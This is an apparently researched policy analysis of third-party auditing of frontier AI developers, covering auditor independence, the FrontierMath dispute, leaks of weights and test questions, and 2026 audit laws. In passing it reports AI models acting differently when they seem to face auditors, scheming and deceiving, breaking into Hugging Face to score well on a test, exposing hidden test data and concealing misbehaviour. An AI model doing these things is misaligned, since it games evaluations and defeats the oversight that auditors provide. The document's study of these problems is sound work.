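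Models may behave differently with embedded auditors than with customers. Krywko describes an August 2026 study in which Transluce, a non-profit AI laboratory, kept the task the same and changed who the model was apparently talking to. Models gave somewhat more cautious answers to people who seemed to work for an AI laboratory. The effect was small on average, and an auditor could avoid it by running some tests through ordinary customer accounts.

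Amodei would let the evaluators publish their findings, but Anthropic could remove security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, though not findings that were merely unfavourable. Edwards expects decisions about what to remove to be political and commercial in practice. An outsider who reads the full text could check those decisions, as METR (2026) did when it reviewed what Anthropic had removed from a report on the sabotage risk of its model Claude Opus 4.6. The same check on an auditor's report would require a second reader whom the developer cannot dismiss.

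Rules against leaks can also discourage criticism. METR tells its staff not to use non-public information when commenting on a developer, and to avoid sweeping statements, such as that no company is close to being able to do a certain task. Such a statement could reveal the result of a private test. But these rules also give employees few ways to say that they think an official report is too mild.

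None of this proves that AI auditors are captured, and some have published findings unwelcome to developers. METR (2026) judged in May that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated AI research, criticising the report's reasoning and its use of a small-sample survey. A year earlier, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 had included Apollo Research's advice against releasing an early version, which had schemed and deceived at high rates. Developers and auditors can evidently tolerate some disagreement. But METR was disputing an argument in a report, and Apollo was testing a version that Anthropic went on to change. It is harder to predict what an auditor would do if a finding threatened the release of a finished model.

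Nobody has measured how much industry influence changes the results of AI audits. In 2024 Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about regulatory capture. Fifteen mentioned companies' power to set the agenda, ten mentioned influence over academics, and seven mentioned the status of companies and their staff. These were opinions about policy as a whole rather than audits in particular.

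In response, eight organisations, including METR, Transluce, RAND and AVERI, founded the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025. Its first standard, AEF-1, is meant to ensure minimum levels of independence, access and transparency in outside evaluations. A shared standard helps an evaluator negotiate better terms if the developer cannot hire another evaluator that accepts worse ones. All eight founders are American or British, so a developer could still look for an evaluator in another country.

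### The FrontierMath dispute

A dispute over a mathematics test showed how a confidential contract can hide an evaluator's dependence on the company whose models it tests. In November 2024 the research group Epoch AI presented FrontierMath, a set of unpublished problems that could take a specialist hours or days. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of them, compared with no more than about 2% for any earlier model. The same day, Epoch added an acknowledgement of OpenAI's support to its paper.

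In January 2025 a user of the online forum LessWrong drew attention to the funding and pointed out that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about it. Carina Hong, a doctoral student at Stanford, said six contributors had told her they had not known that OpenAI would have exclusive access.

Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch replied that the contract had forbidden Epoch to disclose the partnership until around the launch of o3, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder. OpenAI had most of the problems and solutions, but had promised verbally not to train on them. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, believed OpenAI's score but said that Epoch could not vouch for it before running its own test on problems OpenAI had not seen. Epoch later explained that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems, and that Epoch would withhold the solutions to 50.

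In April 2025 Epoch tested the public version of o3 and measured about 10%. The public version was not the model OpenAI had tested in December, OpenAI may have used more computing power, and the set of problems had changed, so this result does not show that OpenAI cheated. But cheating would hardly have been a possible explanation if OpenAI had not held the solutions.

The makers of ARC-AGI, a test of abstract reasoning, were more careful with the same model, OpenAI's o3. According to Bucknall and colleagues, the makers tested o3 only on "semi-private" questions and withheld their most secret set so that OpenAI could not record it. This protected their best questions but left one of the most important models of the time untested on them.

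The FrontierMath contract did not involve a false report, so it was not collusion. There is no publicly documented case of an AI auditor colluding with a developer, but this is only weak evidence that none has occurred, because successful collusion leaves no public record and confidentiality clauses would hide much of the evidence. False financial accounts tend to be discovered when the money runs out, as Wirecard's were, but a false report that an AI model is safe might be discovered only after an accident.

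Publishing audit contracts would reveal who can veto a conclusion, but not whether the parties have a secret side deal. After two of its models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI (2026) brought in METR and Redwood Research to assess the models' behaviour and announced that both organisations would publish the terms of their engagement. Other developers could do the same without revealing anything about their models.

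### Leaks of models and test questions

The best-known leak of model weights began in February 2023, when Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA models to approved academics and other researchers. Within about a week, somebody had posted them on the internet forum 4chan for anyone to download. In January 2024 an employee of an early customer of Mistral, a French developer, leaked one of Mistral's older models. Both developers had given outsiders the model files themselves, and Meta could not take them back.

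In April 2026 a private online group gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had kept from general release. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group guessed where to find the model using information about Anthropic's practices that hackers had earlier taken from Mercor, a training-data supplier. According to The Next Web, Anthropic found no evidence that the access had extended beyond the contractor's systems. The group used the model but is not known to have copied its weights. Auditors collect a great deal of similar information about developers' practices, which may seem harmless until someone combines it with a contractor's login, as happened here.

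In an alleged case of spying by an OpenAI employee, staff found a recording device on 30 September 2026 in a USB port behind a television in an executive conference room. Cameras had filmed an engineer near the room on several days, although he had no right to attend meetings there, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). The authorities arrested him on 9 October and charged him with using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations. It was unclear at first whether the device had recorded anything (Al-Monitor's *Saudi employee arrested for allegedly bugging OpenAI office* (2026)). Prosecutors later alleged that a Saudi military official had bought plane tickets for the engineer's family, CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* (2026) reported. By mid-October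 the government had not charged him with espionage or said whether he was working for anyone else, according to the Washington Post, which Slashdot's *Saudi OpenAI Employee's Arrest Revives Fears US Tech Companies Are Hiring Spies* (2026) quoted.

None of these cases came through an auditor, and there is no publicly documented case of model weights or access to an unreleased model leaking through one.

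METR (2026) regards two security incidents that year as near-misses. In March, attackers stole computing credits through a researcher's web application, written largely by AI, which had silently switched off its own login check. METR did not notice the theft for three weeks, partly because its ordinary tests also use huge amounts of computing and partly because nobody was paying for the credits. In May, attackers probed METR's systems, apparently looking for money and perhaps for access to the most capable models. METR had meant the database behind an exposed endpoint to hold only data from non-sensitive models, but had accidentally included outputs from more sensitive ones. An independent security researcher found and reported the flaw, and METR paid a reward. METR thinks it very unlikely that the attackers saw the data.

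No AI audit is known to have caused a leak, but that is little evidence of how well auditors would protect weights, because they have hardly ever held any. The record is also too short to establish that leaks are rare. If each audit had a 5% chance of causing a leak, as in the earlier examples, there would be no leaks in 60 audits about 5% of the time (0.95⁶⁰ = 0.046). A leak rate of 5% per audit could therefore be confidently rejected only after about 60 deep-access audits without a leak, and only if any leak would have come to light.

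Test questions can leak through the model being tested, a route that most security plans overlook. According to TechCentral.ie (2026), two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face during a test while looking for information that would help them do well on it. GPT-5.6 Sol also found ways to reveal information about METR's hidden tests. An auditor that keeps the answers on the same network as the model therefore has to protect them from the model as well as from the developer.

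Auditors have also failed to contain the model they were testing. In August 2026, Willison (2026) quoted an OpenAI disclosure about a test that Irregular ran. The test was supposed to have no internet connection but did, and its invented target happened to share a name with a real website. No secrets leaked, but the model attacked that website, which had no part in the test.

### The developers' case for less access

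Developers have an argument for restricting access whether or not auditors have leaked before. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) says that its member companies, which include several leading developers, want assessors to receive only the information they need, and to prove that they can protect it before they receive any. Some tests may be impossible to repeat outside the company because they use secret techniques or equipment that the developer cannot share securely. The Forum also points out that few organisations can do rigorous and secure assessments. A developer that gave deep access to an unprepared auditor could lose an asset worth billions, while a better audit would mostly benefit other people.

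The auditor METR thinks it is reasonable for developers to check reports for secrets, and since the attacks it has hired a security lead and separated its public websites from its internal systems. But it doubts that brief tests before release will be enough in future. METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating and hiding misbehaviour, because the faults were visible. If later models showed far fewer faults, METR would worry that they had learned to hide them, and an auditor would need deep access to the developer's internal systems to find out.

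Both sides could agree to give auditors only the minimum access they need and still disagree about who decides what that minimum is. The IAEA may also ask only for the information it needs, but an international agreement defines its task. The Forum leaves the timing and depth of an assessment to the developer, which has an interest in keeping it narrow. It also suggests that sufficiently independent employees could carry out some open-ended assessments, but these would not be outside checks.

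The record of leaks supports strict security for everyone with access, whether employees, contractors or auditors. A developer that lets contractors work with an unreleased model has little reason to refuse an auditor similar access under stricter controls. This argument does not extend to giving auditors a copy of the weights, which few tests require.

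## The audit laws and pledges of 2026, tested against the three failures

In most places, an AI developer can still decide whether to admit an outside auditor. That will change in Illinois in 2028, under a law the governor signed on 7 July 2026. California passed two laws about auditors in September, and later that month six companies pledged at the White House to hire outside auditors. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI has included terms for outside evaluators since July 2025. All of these measures let the developer choose its auditor, and none provides for regular back-checks.

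### What the texts require

From 1 January 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires developers to hire an outside auditor every year if they have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), neither California nor New York has such a requirement.

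The auditor checks whether the developer has met the act's requirements, chiefly to publish a safety framework and follow it. A developer that follows a weak framework can therefore pass. The auditor may see all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, but the act doesn't mention tests on the model, access to the weights or a minimum amount of time.

After receiving the report, the developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. It also sends the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. The developer decides what to redact to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and must justify the redactions as far as those concerns permit. It must keep the full report while the model is in use and for five years afterwards. The act exempts unredacted reports that the state holds from freedom-of-information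 requests, so legislators evidently expected officials to have some, but no clause requires a developer to hand one over.

Accounts of California's SB 813 differ because legislators rewrote it several times. Under the first version listed in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the attorney general would have approved private certifiers, and courts would have presumed that a developer with a certified model had taken reasonable care. A later version created a state commission to write audit standards. Amendments of 24 August removed the commission and the state-written standards, according to a letter from BSA, a software trade group.

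Some descriptions of the law are outdated. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the final law beneath a summary that still describes the commission. *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (Fox-Sowell, 2026) refers to California's "new audit requirements", but the law does not require any developer to undergo an audit.

The final text gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to publish criteria for designating "independent verification organisations" and procedures for suspending them. The agency must consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, so the companies will help write the criteria for their own auditors. A designated organisation reports each year on its methods, governance and funding, but not on what its audits found. A developer sued for harm can cite an audit in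 its defence, though the audit does not settle the case. This gives developers a reason to seek audits, but also to prefer lenient ones.

The second California law creates a register of auditors. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), nobody may sell or conduct a "covered" AI audit from 1 January 2029 without registering. The term covers only checks of the internal controls that a company needs to comply with state law, so an evaluator who measures whether a model can attack a power grid may fall outside the register. Legislators also dropped a ban on disclosing confidential information and a 12-month ban on taking a job with the audited company afterwards, both of which were in earlier drafts. An individual auditor may not discuss a job with the developer during the audit but could start work there the day after it ends.

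The EU code binds only companies that sign it, although signing is a convenient way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act. Meta refused to sign in 2025. A signatory must let independent outside evaluators test a new model for the most serious risks. It can skip the tests if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if the company cannot find a qualified evaluator, for example after an open call lasting 20 business days. The second exception could apply often, because there are so few evaluators. The code is also the only one of these regimes that protects the auditor's secrets from the developer, because it forbids developers to store or analyse the evaluators' test questions and the model's answers without permission.

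In the White House accord of 29 September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX promised four layers of control at each company: controls on the company's models, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor who checks them again, and a board committee that receives everyone's reports. President Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duties (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Stan reported that the companies have until 31 December to hire the auditor and until 31 January 2027 to adopt minimum standards for their controls. The auditors will thus start work before they have agreed standards to apply, and the accord sets no deadline for them to finish.

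| | Illinois | California | EU code | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | Developer | Developer, from the register | Developer | Developer |
| Who pays | Developer; pay may not depend on the result | Normally the developer; a designated organisation's pay may not depend on the result | Normally the developer | Normally the developer |
| Which ties the rules bar | A financial interest of either party in the other | Interests likely to impair judgement; auditing one's own work; job talks during the audit; using staff who worked on the same matter for the developer in the past 12 months | Financial, operational or management dependence | The auditor must be "independent" |
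| How the rules protect secrets | Developer may insist on review at its premises and forbid notes and copies | A designated organisation risks suspension for lapses in cybersecurity | Evaluators need security procedures and must accept confidentiality; developer may not record tests without permission | No known terms |
| Who receives the full report | Developer | Developer | Developer; the European Commission receives the developer's own report on the model and any available evaluators' reports | A committee of the developer's board |
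| Who inspects the auditor | Nobody | The state agency, if it chooses to act on a complaint | Nobody, but the Commission can test the model itself | Nobody |
| What a false report costs | Developer: up to $1 million, then up to $3 million; auditor: nothing under the act | Auditor: removal from the register and referral to the attorney general | Developer: up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the AI Act; auditor: nothing under the code | No legal penalty |

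The Illinois fines are low. A developer that skips its audit faces a fine of at most $1 million the first time, and Brundage and colleagues estimated that an audit at the second of their four assurance levels costs $1 million or more. Concern for their reputations will probably deter large developers from skipping the audit and paying the fine, but $1 million is very little compared with what a developer could gain by hiding a dangerous ability. The EU could fine a company with $50 billion in revenue up to $1.5 billion.

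Under three of the four regimes, the rules impose no penalty on an auditor that lies, although the economic models rely on the threat of a loss to keep auditors honest. Such an auditor mainly risks losing future work, which it could also lose by reporting honestly.

### Three test cases

Suppose first that an auditor's employee copies the developer's model weights onto a private drive. The Illinois rules are strongest before this happens, because the developer can require the auditor to work on the developer's premises and forbid copying. If the employee succeeds anyway, the theft may show up in the developer's access logs. But the developer doesn't have to report it, because the rules make the theft of weights a reportable incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury". A thief could have been using the model for months before that happens. The next yearly audit covers the developer's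 security practices, but the same firm may carry it out and would have to report on its own employee.

Under the EU code, a developer must report a serious security breach, including the theft of weights, to the European Commission's AI Office within five days of learning of it. A regulator would therefore hear of this case if the developer noticed the copying and obeyed the rule. California's agency must consider cybersecurity lapses when it decides whether to suspend a designated organisation, but neither of the new laws requires anyone to report them to the agency. The White House accord adds only the developer's own controls. Stealing trade secrets is a crime in all these places, but prosecutors can't act until they learn of the theft.

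In the second case, an auditor softens its findings to keep a client, as the lead auditor in the grid audit did by discounting two successful intrusions. The Illinois rule against financial interests doesn't prevent this, because the hope of another contract is not an investment in the developer, and the act expressly permits the fee. The published report must describe the auditor's methods and any conflicts of interest, so an outside expert might notice an odd method, unless the developer has redacted it. Otherwise the softened finding would be discovered only if a later auditor repeated the test, and a developer satisfied with its auditor has no reason to hire a different one.

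A Californian investigator would have more to examine, because registered auditors must keep the evidence behind their results for ten years and list important gaps in what they could see. But the agency investigates only after somebody reports misconduct, and an auditor's staff won't report a decision they all consider reasonable. Licensed accountants can follow their own profession's rules on independence instead of the register's, and the state's accountancy board handles complaints against them.

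The European Commission comes closest to having the power to back-check. Under the AI Act, it can test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and repeating the intrusion tests would expose the softened result. But nothing requires it to test a random sample of models, so a developer may reasonably expect that nobody will repeat any particular test. Under the accord, the board committee hears from both the internal team and the outside auditor, and could notice if they disagreed. Enron's audit committee was in much the same position and did not stop the fraud.

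In the third case, collusion, a developer secretly trains a second model and the auditor agrees to leave it out of the report. Illinois requires large developers to send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set. A developer hiding a model would leave it out of the summary too. European law requires developers to notify the Commission within two weeks when a model passes 10²⁵ operations, but a cheating developer wouldn't do that either. The Commission can demand documents, but it needs some reason to suspect that one is missing.

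None of the four regimes uses an independent measurement that could contradict the two conspirators. None requires inspectors to count chips, record network traffic or compare a data centre's electricity use with its declared work. The hidden run would be discovered only if somebody who knew about it talked or the model later caused visible harm.

### Private auditors under an oversight body

Brundage and colleues want private auditors to work under a body that reads their full reports and can inspect their work. The main advantage is that private firms can hire scarce experts at market wages, while the state needs only enough experts to check them. SB 813 partly creates such a body, because California's agency will be able to designate and suspend auditors. The agency would still need the right to read unredacted reports and the staff to repeat some of the tests. Virginia may go further,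 as the Transparency Coalition expects the state's legislature to consider an auditor-licensing bill in early 2027, after a study that lawmakers ordered this year.

California's agency estimated that an earlier draft of AB 1405 would cost $5 million to $10 million a year to run, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025). Registration fees may not exceed the cost of the scheme. If they covered all of it and 100 auditors registered, each would owe $50,000 to $100,000 a year. A large accounting firm could easily afford that, but a small non-profit might not. The register could then push the market towards firms that also sell advice to the companies they audit.

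BSA objected that it was premature for a single state to create its own framework for verification organisations. The objection has some force, because the state has few accepted standards for judging auditors, and a bad early rule could entrench poor methods. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes the same dilemma, in which acting too early can lock in ineffective policies and acting too late leaves people exposed. The report concerns SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier models, under which developers design and publish their own safety practices. It cautions that the state still has to strengthen its system of outside assessment and ensure that it gets enough information about serious incidents.

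The contributors' careers also show how small the field is. After working on the report but before its publication in November 2026, one writer moved to Anthropic, another joined California's Office of Emergency Services, and a member of the advisory group moved to OpenAI. These moves are not evidence of bias in the report, but an oversight body would recruit from the same small field and would need stricter cooling-off rules than those California has just adopted for auditors.

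The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-liberties organisation in Washington, cautioned in its 2025 survey *Assessing AI* that no single scope of assessment or degree of independence can serve every purpose for which people want AI audits. A state designation could hide this. An organisation that is good at checking documents against a statute may be poor at finding an AI ability that nobody suspected, yet the public would see the same official title for both kinds of work.

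An oversight body can also be captured or weakened, as the recent history of the PCAOB suggests, so outsiders would need to check its inspections.

### Government auditors

Stein and colleagues propose that public officials take part directly in the most sensitive tests. Officials do not need the developer to hire them again, and the state can punish a leak more severely than a contract can.

The main objection is that the state has interests of its own. It could be tempted to keep the attack methods its testers find, much as American intelligence exploited the UN inspections in Iraq. It may also want domestic companies to win, or change its mind about testing after an election. Mascellino reported that on the day of the accord, Trump thought AI companies should police themselves.

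Secrecy makes these dangers harder to judge. In September 2026 a coalition of advocacy groups asked the president to publish the voluntary framework under which the federal government reviews frontier models. Their letter, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), objected to a confidential process that gives the government priority access. The government has good reasons to keep test questions and results secret, but few of them apply to the review's rules. Without seeing the rules, outsiders cannot tell whether officials can refuse a developer's request to drop a test.

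Stein and colleagues would leave the other tests to private auditors. This split has the same weakness as any audit divided into compartments, so the two groups' tasks would have to overlap somewhere.

### Payment by insurers or a levy

An insurer that covers a developer's accidents loses money when an audit is wrong, so it has a reason to pay for an accurate one. The Hartford Steam Boiler company has inspected the boilers it insures since the 1860s, when boiler explosions often killed people in American factories and on steamships. Because it saw many small accidents, it could learn which inspections worked.

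AI insurers would have few accidents to learn from, and they would not bear the largest losses. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $50 billion in damage, and the policy pays at most $1 billion. The expected loss is $50 million a year in total, but only $1 million for the insurer. The insurer would therefore pay at most $1 million for an audit that removed the whole risk, about the price of one moderate audit. The Illinois act counts property damage above $1 billion as catastrophic, but in this example the insurer would have no financial stake in damage beyond that amount. A developer could also switch to an insurer with less demanding auditors, much as car owners in New York chose lenient testing stations.

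Paying auditors from a levy avoids the limit on the insurer's interest. Illinois's act already levies each large developer for a share of the cost of administering the law. The state could extend that levy to pay the auditors and have an official pick them at random, as in Gujarat. If six developers each needed a $1 million audit and the state repeated one audit in four, the total would average $7.5 million, or $1.25 million per developer.

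Whoever manages the fund would become a new target for lobbying, and with only six companies paying, each would have a strong interest in keeping the budget small. Even with a levy, auditors would still rely on developers' goodwill for access to unreleased models, as METR does. A law would therefore have to guarantee access as well as payment. The Illinois phrase about "reasonably necessary" materials leaves much room for argument.

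### Protected whistleblowers

Whistleblowers can expose collusion even if every official check has failed, and they cost very little. Illinois forbids developers from punishing safety staff who report a violation or a serious danger to the authorities. It also requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel and to send monthly updates to anyone who uses it to make a report. A separate clause applies to employees of any employer, so it may protect the auditor's staff too. AB 1405 protects employees of registered auditors who report their own firm. The EU's whistleblower law also covers people who work for a company's contractors.

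The chance that somebody reports depends on how many people know. If ten people know about the hidden training run and each has an independent 10% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 65%. If only three know, it falls to 27%. Their decisions may not be independent, because they may all hold shares that would lose value if the run were exposed.

Protection from dismissal doesn't make up for such a loss. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of what it collects when penalties exceed $1 million. Illinois offers no reward, and even 30% of its maximum fine for a first violation would be only $300,000. A larger reward would require larger fines and might attract false accusations, so the state would have to confirm each report before paying. An investigator could often confirm a secret training run from computing records once someone had revealed where to look.
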